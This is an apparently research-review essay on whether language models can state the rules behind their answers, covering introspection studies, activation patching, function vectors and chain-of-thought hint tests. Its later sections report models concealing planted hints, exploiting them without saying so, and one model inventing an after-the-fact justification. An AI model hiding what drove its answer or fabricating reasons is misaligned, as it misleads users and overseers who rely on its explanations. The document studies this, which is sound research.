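Suppose the first table in the lookup task lists α as 9 and β as 4, and the second lists 5 as green. The right answer for α and β is green, because 9 − 4 = 5. The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model has to learn it from the training examples. Each example has new random tables, so memorizing colors doesn't help. If a model reliably answers correctly on new tables, we can tell without looking inside it that it must somehow have arrived at the difference between the two numbers. A correct account of its answer has to mention that difference.

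The team asked each model to justify its answer and, for every task except chess, asked it for the rules in a separate conversation. Another language model, which had the true rules, judged the replies. Both models improved at all four tasks but could explain only sorting. For the other three, they made up reasons. One reply about Hot Square Capture claimed that a move was valid if the square between the two pieces was hot, which is not a rule of the game.

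Even the sorting result may be largely due to guessing. Increasing order is the first rule most people would think of, and the model could see the sorted list when it gave its justification. The team found the same problem with a version of the lookup task that used addition. The models often stated the correct rule, but they had guessed addition about as often before any training.

The team also trained both models on Hot Square Capture by letting them reason in writing before moving and rewarding good moves. Both learned to play, but neither learned to state the rules, and gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it didn't know them.

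These are small models with very narrow training. The ones that learned to sort did notably worse when they had to insert a number into a sorted list, so they may not have learned sorting in a general form. The long chess training damaged the models' ability to explain anything about the game. The lookup task is less open to these objections, because the team checked performance on unfamiliar tables and the missing step is very simple to describe.

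### Functions learned from scattered examples

Other fine-tuned models have stated what they learned. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 96,000 short documents about 19 arithmetic functions, each with a random six-letter name. For example, if "rkadzu" divides by three and rounds down, one document might show that it turns 19 into 6. No document contained a description of what any function does.

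Treutlein and colleagues then asked the model to define each function, with no examples in the prompt. It wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions, including some with large constants such as x + 883, but had trouble with functions that both multiply and add. To allow for lucky guesses, they measured how often the model gave the same definition when asked about a different function's name. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time.

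The same method worked for facts about the world. GPT-3.5 was trained only on distances and directions between known cities and places with labels like "City 50337". It then correctly named the city behind the label 56% of the time.

Treutlein and colleagues think it unlikely that the model recalled some training examples when asked and worked out the rule on the spot. Their reason is that GPT-3.5 did worse when they put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and didn't let it reason in writing. This argument is convincing for the cities, where learning from the prompt essentially failed, but weaker for the functions, where GPT-3.5 did learn something from the prompt.

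Several things may explain why GPT-3.5 could define its functions when the models in Ryd's study couldn't describe a subtraction. An expression like x + 14 is short and common in code, and each function had a name the model could attach a definition to. When Treutlein and colleagues removed the names and mixed two functions, GPT-3.5 identified the right pair more often than chance but did poorly overall.

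Models can also describe some of their learned tendencies. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. A commenter on the forum post suggests that this might be easier than describing a table lookup because people who take risky bets are a familiar type with a name, while people who convert symbols into numbers and subtract them are not. A model that learns to choose like risk-takers may therefore also learn to describe itself the way they do.

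On that account, the training teaches the model the self-description along with the behavior, so the model can report its choices correctly without examining them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) accept that this could explain the result, so they gave models preferences that have no familiar name.

### Preferences nobody could guess

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute i has a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and the character picks the option o with the higher score:

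Σ ωᵢ · oᵢ

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that different attributes are comparable. Suppose only two attributes matter, with a weight of 60 for natural light and −30 for size. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 54 − 24 = 30. One with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 30 − 3 = 27, so Macbeth takes the first.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models any of the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. The learned weights correlated closely with the intended ones (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini).

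In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred their weights from their past choices, because these conversations didn't include those choices.

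A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the learned weights unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

This is good evidence that a model can report something it has learned and could not have guessed. But the learned weights only summarize the model's choices, and a model could choose as if it multiplied and added five numbers while doing something quite different. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know whether their models introspect.

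### Rules about colored shapes

In the experiments so far, researchers knew the rule because they had trained it into the model. Researchers can also let a model find its own rule, then check whether the rule it states fits its behavior. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman did this in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, using the task in which learners work out which colored shapes are "wudsy". Ellis used the same task to test his Bayesian model of human learners.

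After each set of labeled shapes, GPT-4 stated a rule and then labeled a new set. Loo and colleagues turned the stated rules into programs, corrected many by hand, and compared the programs' labels with GPT-4's. For rules that use only "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4's labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time. By the end of the task, GPT-4 had found the true rule in only 44% of cases.

Some of the other rules depend on how a shape compares with the rest of its set, and GPT-4 didn't find any of these. In one case the true rule was "same color as all other objects of the same shape". GPT-4 stated the rule as "blue, or a triangle, or a green circle, or a yellow rectangle", which fit only 58% of the labels it had seen. Yet in a sample of these harder rules, the labels GPT-4 gave still agreed with its stated rule 95.5% of the time. Loo and colleagues conclude that the simplest explanation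 is that the stated rule and the labels come from a common representation.

A possible simpler explanation is that GPT-4 applied the rule it had just written, since it stated the rule before labeling the shapes in the same reply. GPT-4 also labeled shapes less accurately when it had to state a rule. Its accuracy on the last quarter of each task fell from 98.7% to 93.4% on the easier rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% on the harder ones. This suggests that it labeled at least some shapes in another way when it didn't have to state a rule.

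A Brown University thesis, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), tested this by having a small Llama 3.1 model label a shape first and then state its rule. In one test, the experimenters changed the label in the model's reply, for example from True to False, before the model stated its rule. The stated rule changed about 90% of the time. The swap should have made no difference if the model was reporting the rule behind its original label, so it seems to have produced a rule to fit the changed label.

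Another test replaced the shape with a different one that should get the same label. The model's stated rule changed meaningfully about 80% of the time. This result is harder to interpret without knowing how often the model would state a different rule if the input stayed the same.

The thesis also describes a test that copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run to another. Some of these changes flipped the label, but none changed the stated rule. The thesis takes this as a sign that the model has two separate representations of the rule. For one of the two rules tested, however, the changes that flipped the label were made where the model reads the new shape. They may have made the model misread a circle as a triangle, which would flip the label without changing the rule.

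All these results are preliminary, and the thesis notes that the small model did poorly when it had to both label and state rules. Larger Llama models did better than GPT-4 at this combined task, but the thesis doesn't report these tests on them.

### What people can report

People also follow rules they can't state. The thesis summarizes a study by Reber and Lewis (1977), in which people learned to recognize strings that followed an artificial grammar. Surprisingly often, those who did well could give no formal reason for their choices, or gave an irrelevant one. Similarly, Loo and colleagues note that the people who originally did the "wudsy" task generally gave descriptions much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying.

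In *A Case of Syntactical Learning and Judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) disputed the conclusion that such knowledge is unconscious. They asked people to mark the part of each string that made it acceptable or unacceptable, and the marks predicted people's judgments well. People may have been following small, imperfect rules that they could report, while experimenters compared their reports with the full grammar. We could easily make the same mistake with GPT-4, whose stated rules about shapes match the true rules poorly but match its own labels very well.

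Wrong reports can be more misleading than missing ones. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain such choices with everyday theories about what makes someone like a product. Their evidence is that outsiders who only hear about a situation tend to give the same explanations as the people in it.

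Smith and Miller (1978) replied that this test was partly unfair, because an effect like this one shows up only when we compare many people, and a single shopper sees only one choice. They thought it more useful to ask when people's reports are accurate than whether they ever are. Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave a partial answer in *Verbal Reports as Data*. People can report what they are attending to while they work on a task, but when asked later why they did something, they often have to infer the reason.

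The same distinction may matter for language models. Asking a model to explain an answer it produced in one step is like asking a shopper about the stockings, since the model may be able to base its explanation only on the question and its answer.

### Comparing the model with an outside observer

Experiments on models need the same control that Nisbett and Wilson used, a comparison with outsiders. A model can report its rule correctly by inferring it afresh from the examples in its prompt or from its own earlier outputs, and another model could do that too. If a second model with the same data states the rule just as well, the first model's report is not evidence that it has special access to its own workings.

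Researchers call such access *privileged access*. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tested for it by training models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted its own behavior better than other models trained on the same data predicted it. But as Plunkett and colleagues note, a model could do this by silently working out its answer and then describing it, which wouldn't require knowing anything about how it gets the answer.

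Mayne and colleagues found a similar advantage for a model's own explanations, including in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before they answer. Access to hidden reasoning, which an outsider doesn't see, might explain the advantage in reasoning models but not in Gemma 3.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what affects their answers. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: B". Qwen3-8B also had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. Its predictions were exactly right 9% of the time before training and 83% after. A Llama model trained the same way to predict Qwen3-8B's answers was exactly right 58% of the time.

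Another of their results suggests that the advantage may come from similarity to the model being explained, so that a closely related model can have the same "privileged" access as the model itself. They trained several models to describe what individual features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. The older Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while a much larger Llama model did worse on most measures.

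According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues asked models to report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged that of other models.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of behaviors. They collected odd behaviors from realistic conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behavior. The models' predictions improved, even on conversations from a different source, but the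 researchers don't claim that the models used introspection or privileged access.

The task may also affect the results. Questions with planted hints all have the same possible cause. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on such questions but only 2 on more general ones. When the causes vary more, a model may improve mainly by learning what tends to influence language models in general.

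A model's report may be accurate even if an outside observer could match it. If GPT-4 labels strings by looking for "lizard" and works out from the examples that this must be the rule, its statement is correct. But we could have learned the same thing by showing the examples to another model, and the report will be wrong in the same cases as that model's guess.

The most informative test would therefore use a rule that can't be determined from the visible examples alone. We could train a model to take the first item of a list if it is greater than five, and otherwise the smallest, and check that it does so on many lists. We would then show it [2,5,9], [1,8,4] and [6,3,7] with their outputs and ask which rule it follows. An observer who saw only those examples would probably answer "take the first item". If the trained model stated the longer rule, it would have to be drawing on something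 it had learned in training, not just on the examples.

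## What the model's internal activity shows about rules

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from what models write. Researchers with access to a model can also change some of the numbers it computes while producing an answer and see whether the answer changes. If a model answers by applying a rule, some of those numbers should represent the rule.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59 in one word. When asked how it got that answer, it describes the method people learn at school: 6 + 9 makes 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9.

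Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different process. The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced how the features influenced one another and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other computes the last digit, which must be 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

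Claude correctly says that it added the 6 and the 9, and the method it describes always gives the correct sum. But the traced paths contain no carried 1, so the account is output-consistent but not faithful. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such explanations. On the fourth view, this is how a stated rule comes to differ from the way the model reaches its answer.

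The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. The results are therefore better evidence that the two paths exist than that Claude doesn't carry anywhere else.

Changing the features is a stronger test than observing them. In one text, the model had to predict the year in a citation, which depended on adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so these features help determine the last digit. But this swap doesn't show whether the model carries, because both sums carry a 1.

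We could test whether the model carries by giving it 36 + 59 and replacing its features for 6 + 9 with those for 1 + 2. If it carries, it would now have nothing to carry and should answer 83. If it instead combines a rough sum of 92 with a last digit of 3, it should answer 93.

The method can also support a model's account. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. But when it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of the calculation.

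Claude computed the sum using two partial procedures, neither of which is a rule for addition by itself. But Claude learned to add during training, not from examples in a prompt, so this case can't show how often a model misdescribes a rule it has just inferred. Tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work, which makes it hard to collect enough cases to find out.

### Copying activity from one run to another

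A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, and components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

*Activation patching* copies some of this activity from one run into another. Suppose one prompt contains ten examples of a rule and a second contains none. Researchers run the model on the first prompt and save the output of a few attention heads. They then run it on the second prompt, replace those heads' output with the saved output, and let the rest of the model run as usual. If the model now follows the rule, the saved output must have carried something that matters for following it.

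A *function vector* is a list of numbers that makes a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Researchers average the model's activity over many prompts that demonstrate the task, then add the result to its activity on a new prompt. A vector made from pairs of opposites can lead the model to answer "small" when the prompt contains only "big". Todd and colleagues introduced the term in 2024, and Hendel and colleagues had described similar "task vectors" in 2023. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), the hypothesis behind this work is that a model first forms a representation of the task from the examples and then applies it to the new case.

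Using a function vector seems much like stating a rule and applying it, except that the vector is not a sentence. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can control a model's answers even where the logit lens, a standard way of translating internal activity into words, fails to decode them.

### The first word or the second?

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used both techniques on a very simple inductive task. Each example has three words. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, as in "river, chair, river", and under ABB it repeats the second. The model then has to complete "apple, stone". The words are arbitrary, so their meanings don't help.

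Yang, Campbell and colleagues had earlier found a circuit for this task, which is a set of attention heads that work together in three stages:

1. *Symbolic abstraction* heads turn the words into variables, so that "river, chair, river" becomes A, B, A.
2. *Symbolic induction* heads continue the pattern of variables. After A and B, they predict A.
3. *Retrieval* heads find the word that the variable stands for, which is "apple" in the new case.

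Wessel looked for the circuit in three small models. One of them, Google's Gemma 2-2B, follows ABA 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten, so Wessel could compare the circuit before and after the model followed the rule reliably. The table shows how often Gemma followed ABA when Wessel patched in activity from a prompt with ten examples.

| What Wessel patched | No examples | One example |
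|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 17% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 0.5% | 9% |
| Induction heads, from a prompt with different words | 23% | 54% |
| Induction heads, from a prompt that shared words | 31% | 71% |
| Retrieval heads | 18% | 67% |
| All stages that the prompt allows | 56% | 88% |

The abstraction heads act on the third word of each example, so Wessel couldn't patch them when there were no examples. That left 16 heads to patch, out of 208 in the model, and patching them raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Given the same words, the model answered "A" when the patched activity came from an ABA prompt and "B" when it came from an ABB prompt.

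The increases to 56% and 88% overstate how much of this is due to a rule. The prompt that supplied the activity ended with the same two words as the prompt that received it, so the retrieval heads could have carried the answer word itself. Wessel argues that injecting only the answer should have raised accuracy to the 99% that Gemma reaches with ten examples. But accuracy could also have fallen short because the injection was incomplete.

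The row with different words is better evidence, because a prompt that never contained "apple" can't supply it as the answer. Patching only the induction heads from such a prompt raised accuracy from 1% to 23% with no examples and from 17% to 54% with one example. The result was stronger in Llama 3.1-8B, where sharing words made almost no difference. But in Qwen 3-4B, this patch had almost no effect on ABA without examples (0% to 1%).

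The function vector avoids the problem too, since averaging over many prompts removes the particular words. Wessel added a vector v to the model's activity h:

new h = h + s · v

Here s controls the vector's strength. With s at 25, accuracy on prompts without examples rose from 1% to 86% for ABA and from 11% to 89% for ABB. A random vector of the same size reduced accuracy to almost zero. When Wessel switched off the retrieval heads, ABA accuracy fell from 86% to 13%, so the vector seems to supply the rule while these later heads still have to find the word. At its natural strength, with s at 1, the vector raised accuracy only to 2%, so the result at 25 times that strength shows what the circuit can do, but perhaps not what it normally does.

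These results support the idea that the model forms something like a rule from the examples. It partly carries over to new words, and replacing it with one from another rule changes the answer as that rule predicts. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that the middle layers of several models represent a rule in much the same way when the vocabulary changes. The circuit also looks fairly stable, since four of Gemma's five most important induction heads were the same with one example as with ten, although their effect on the answer grew up to eightfold.

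But the circuit was already active after one example, when Gemma got most ABA prompts wrong, so detecting it doesn't show that an answer came from the rule. Wessel also used only two rules and selected heads by whether they distinguished between them. A signal meaning "first" or "second" would be enough to explain the results, even if the heads didn't represent a complete rule.

Wessel didn't ask the models to state the rule. A model with this circuit might state "the third word repeats the first", "the words form a sandwich", or something wrong, and the patching results would be the same in each case.

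### What the answer takes from the examples

Many inductive tasks don't have such a neat rule. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks, sorting film reviews by sentiment and sorting questions into six types. The prompts came in pairs that shared the same examples and new case, but the labels stood for different classes in each prompt. A model could follow the labels only by working out their meaning from the examples.

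The models did so for 79–85% of reviews and 66–73% of questions. When the researchers kept the same texts and labels in the prompt but broke the pairing between them, the figures fell to 42–54% for reviews and 17–26% for questions.

To find out where this information enters the answer, Chen and colleagues used the way attention works. What an attention head adds at the position of the answer is a weighted sum over earlier tokens:

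Σ aₛ · vₛ

Here aₛ is the weight the head gives to token s, and vₛ is the information it takes from that token. Because the head's output is a sum, the researchers could swap just the part that came from the examples between the two prompts. This swap reproduced at least 96% of the effect of the new label meanings on an answer's log probability. The labels alone accounted for 91% to 99% of the effect, and the reviews or questions for 2% to 11%.

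This makes sense if the model has already worked out how texts and labels go together, and the label tokens carry the result. Similarly, in the three-word task, the abstraction heads act on the last word of each example. But a model that copied the label of the most similar example (neighbor-based reasoning) would also get its answer mainly from the labels. It would have no single rule to state, because it would use a different example for each new case. Chen and colleagues' finding that the examples influence the answer through their labels is consistent with both accounts.

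The main experiments used written instructions, such as to answer in a particular format. Cutting off the instruction's influence reduced correct formatting from 100% to below 5%. But when a model had failed to follow an instruction, even increasing that influence sixteenfold never made it choose the required token. The researchers conclude that a model can represent a rule internally without the rule reliably controlling its output. So even a perfect method for reading rules from a model's activity could find a rule the model didn't use.

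In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), researchers gave a model three examples that followed one arithmetic rule, such as addition, and one that followed another, such as multiplication. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activity which rule it represents. The probes detected both rules above the baseline, and the researchers conclude that the model represents competing rules at once, without settling on one early in its processing.

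We would expect this if a stated rule is one sample from many. But a probe may also respond to the odd example because it is in the prompt, even if the model never considers using that example's rule. The researchers also asked for the operation rather than the result, so the probes recorded what happens before the model names a rule, which may differ from what happens before it calculates.

### Operations on colored grids

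Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *CONCEPTARC AT SCALE*, looked for signs of rules in a much richer set of tasks. They wrote a program that generates puzzles like those in ConceptARC and used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, so researchers can check whether a model that solves one grid can solve the others.

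The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

If the model had found the right rule in 63% of puzzles, applied it perfectly in those and failed every grid in the rest, it would have solved all ten grids in 63% of puzzles. If it had had a 63% chance of solving each grid, regardless of the puzzle, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles (0.63¹⁰). The actual figure is between the two. The model's success clearly depends on the puzzle, but its results don't look like those of a system that either has the rule or lacks it.

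As on MiniSCAN, slips can explain some of the inconsistency, since a model that got each grid right 90% of the time would get all ten right in only 35% of puzzles. The researchers tested only open models, so the leading commercial ones may be more consistent. The difficulty of the puzzles was probably not the main obstacle, since in 69% of them every grid could be solved by at least one of the models.

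More examples helped a much smaller network called VARC, which the researchers trained on these puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it solved all ten in 58% of puzzles and its overall accuracy was 77%, so its results on each puzzle were much closer to all or nothing. At least for this network, three examples may have been too few to settle on one rule.

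Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activity just after it had read the three examples. They labeled each puzzle by its concept (such as "inside and outside"), its layout, its way of selecting objects, and the operation applied to them (such as recoloring, removing or moving). They then measured how often the model's activity for one puzzle was closer to its activity for a puzzle with the same label than to its activity for a puzzle with a different label, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

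In the layer where operations stood out most, the figure was 73% for operations, 65% for concepts, 63% for layouts and 58% for selection. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations fell by less than two points. The same pattern was stronger in VARC's internal representations of the puzzles, with 86% for operations and 71% for concepts.

A complete rule states what to do and which objects to do it to. For a rule like "recolor the objects inside the box", these measurements give fairly good evidence that the model represents recoloring, but little evidence that it represents "inside the box". Two puzzles that both involve recoloring can have quite different rules, so we can't tell from clusters of this kind which rule the model found.

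The measurements are also averages over eight sets of examples for each puzzle, which makes the pattern clearer but hides whether the model represents the same rule each time. Qwen3.5-27B reasons at length before it answers, so it may switch to a different rule after the point where the researchers recorded its activity. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the model uses these representations. They suggest testing this by shifting its activity toward the cluster for another operation and checking whether it performs that operation instead.

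### Comparing the internal rule with the stated one

None of these experiments on induced rules compares the model's internal activity with the rule it would state. *BEYOND PREDICTION* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) compares stated rules with answers for the same new cases. This comparison, which MIRAGE lacks, does not require looking inside the model.

The experiment used 48 artificial concepts. Each case had seven or eight attributes, each rated low, medium or high. At most four of the attributes mattered. A concept could require all of the relevant conditions to hold, any one of them, or at least a certain number. The model saw 100 or 200 labeled cases, enough to rule out every concept but the right one. It then labeled new cases directly and, separately, stated the concept.

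Four open models were right 67% to 83% of the time when they answered directly. The concepts they stated gave the right answer only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In 32% to 39% of the cases a model had answered correctly, its stated concept gave the opposite answer. The models did substantially better when given the true concept, so trouble with applying concepts doesn't explain the mismatch.

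Liu, Wan and Liu also examined which parts of a concept the models got wrong. No model listed exactly the right attributes. The models named about seven on average, nearly all of the attributes. Giving a model only the relevant attributes or only their required values usually didn't help much, but giving it both usually led to the right concept. However, adding one unnecessary value to each attribute made recovery worse in 11 of 12 comparisons.

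After training only to state the concepts, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recovered 96% of them, but its direct answers fell from 64% correct to 50%. When the researchers trained it on both tasks, it scored 97% on concepts and 98% on answers. If the model had used its stated concept to answer, training on concepts alone should have improved its answers. Narrow training can damage other abilities, so the model may just have forgotten how to give a label. Either way, a model can state a rule almost perfectly without using it to answer.

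These results are strong evidence that no single rule produced both the answers and the statements, at least in these older models. But they don't show how the models reached their answers. The models might have used a better rule that they couldn't express, several rules at once, or a comparison with similar cases.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) presents GoalScope, a method for putting into words a rule found in a model's internal activity. It takes the activity from a prompt with examples and patches it in while the model processes a second prompt, which asks what task the model is performing. The model's reply can name the rule behind the examples, such as giving a word's opposite or its Spanish translation. Another language model then compares the reply with the true rule.

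To answer our question, we should instead compare the reply with the rule the model states when asked directly. The two would probably agree on easy tasks like opposites, where both are likely to be right. The informative cases are those where the model states a wrong rule or where several rules fit. Agreement still wouldn't prove that the stated rule is the one the model used, because GoalScope also relies on the model to put its internal activity into words. If the model tends to describe tasks in familiar terms, it could give the same wrong description both times.

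The patching test in the Brown University thesis on Llama 3.1 came close to this comparison but didn't establish which rule the patched activity represented.

Researchers could test this with function vectors, without asking the model to describe its activity. Suppose the examples are [9,2,5] with output 9 and [8,4,1] with output 8. "Take the first item" and "take the largest item" both fit, but for [4,2,9] they give 4 and 9. Researchers could write many sets of examples that fit both rules. For each set, they would ask the model for its rule in one run and, in another, record its activity while it answered a new list. They would then group the sets by the rule the model stated and make a function vector from the activity recorded for each group.

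If the stated rules describe what the model uses to answer, adding the first vector to a prompt that contains only [4,2,9] should produce 4, and adding the second should produce 9. If both vectors produce the same answer, the difference between the stated rules probably doesn't reflect a difference in how the model answers. Before trusting that result, the researchers would have to check that vectors made from examples that fit only one of the rules do produce 4 and 9.

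## Does leaving something out make a stated hypothesis unfaithful?

A model may use the rule it states and still leave out something that affected its answer. For example, it might weigh several rules but state only one, or be influenced by the order of the examples and not mention it. Some researchers call such a statement unfaithful because it omits part of the cause, while others call it incomplete, as any short description of a large computation must be.

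Two papers disagree on this partly because they define "faithful" differently. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, counts a model's reasoning as faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, count it as faithful if it matches the computation behind the decision, even if it omits part of that computation. An accurate but incomplete rule is therefore unfaithful by Young's definition but can be faithful by theirs.

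The answer matters to many researchers. In *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model. They challenge that assumption, and Zaman and Srivastava's title is a reply to theirs. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from one kind of experiment.

### The hint test

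A hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to B.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the professor.

If the hint changes 40 answers out of 200, and the model mentions the professor in 10 of those 40, its score is 25%. The other 160 questions don't count because the hint didn't change their answers.

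Because the researchers planted the influence themselves, they don't need to look inside the model to tell whether an explanation omits it. But the test covers only that one influence. An explanation that mentions the professor passes even if it leaves out everything else that affected the answer, so a high score doesn't show that a model's explanations are complete.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They suggested wrong answers to the models, or reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer always came first. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) takes this to mean that written reasoning is sometimes a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

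*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large result on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

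### Newer models and stricter judges

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, excluding the few changed by a hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

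These scores are higher than those from 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, rose from 39% to 74.8%. The increase doesn't show that models have become more open, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria were different, and DeepSeek-R1 may have changed between the studies.

Young also scored the same cases with a second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases and sent the rest to three other language models for a vote. This gave 82.6% overall, but the difference was much larger for some hints:

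| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, phrases and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believed this option was right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag gave this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expected this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gave this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

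The phrase search accepted any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Nearly all the reasoning about the professor's hint mentioned the professor, but Claude often judged that it didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A reader could learn from such a mention that the opinion was a possible influence, but still wouldn't know why the model chose B.

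*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper by Young, adds that a phrase search alone gives 74.4%. Young considers the models' ranking stable across methods, but his figures don't fully support this. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 with Claude as judge and first with the other method.

### What the final answer leaves out

Users of reasoning models often read only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. In another paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint. He examined 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the wrong option that the hint pointed to:

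- In 55.4%, only the reasoning contained such words.
- In 32.4%, both texts did.
- In 11.8%, neither did.
- In 0.5%, only the final answer did.

GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning mentioned the hint in 93% of its cases, and its final answers never did.

The figures overstate how much the models concealed. The prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and many replied with a single letter, which leaves out all reasons, including the hint. The search also counted words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily appear in thousands of words of ordinary reasoning. About 6.5% of the outputs reached a length limit, which may have cut off some final answers.

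Young's individual cases are more informative. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that option A was correct, noted that the answer key gave C, and decided to go with C. Its final answer was just "C". This answer omits how the model chose but contains no false statement about it.

DeepSeek-R1 gave an explanation that was worse than incomplete on a question about diabetic patients with catheters. Its reasoning supported option B, but the hint pointed to D. The model defended D in its final answer on the grounds that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. That argument appears nowhere in its reasoning, so the model apparently made it up afterwards.

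A hint test based only on the final answer gives the same score whether the model simply leaves out the hint or replaces it with something false.

### The case for calling it incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse leaving something out with getting it wrong. A language model performs many operations in parallel, and no readable explanation can include them all, so a missing hint may show only that the explanation is short.

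They tested three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer in a metadata tag, or black squares marking the right option in four example questions and the suggested option in the new one. At least 80% of the chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer did not mention the hint, and with the tag and the squares, nearly all omitted it.

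They then gave the failed chains two other tests. One was a version of Lanham and colleagues' filler test. They replaced the whole chain with three dots, and the chain passed if the answer changed. With the professor's hint, about 20% to 40% of Llama-3.2-3B's failed chains passed this test, while the pass rates for the other two models were mostly below 20%.

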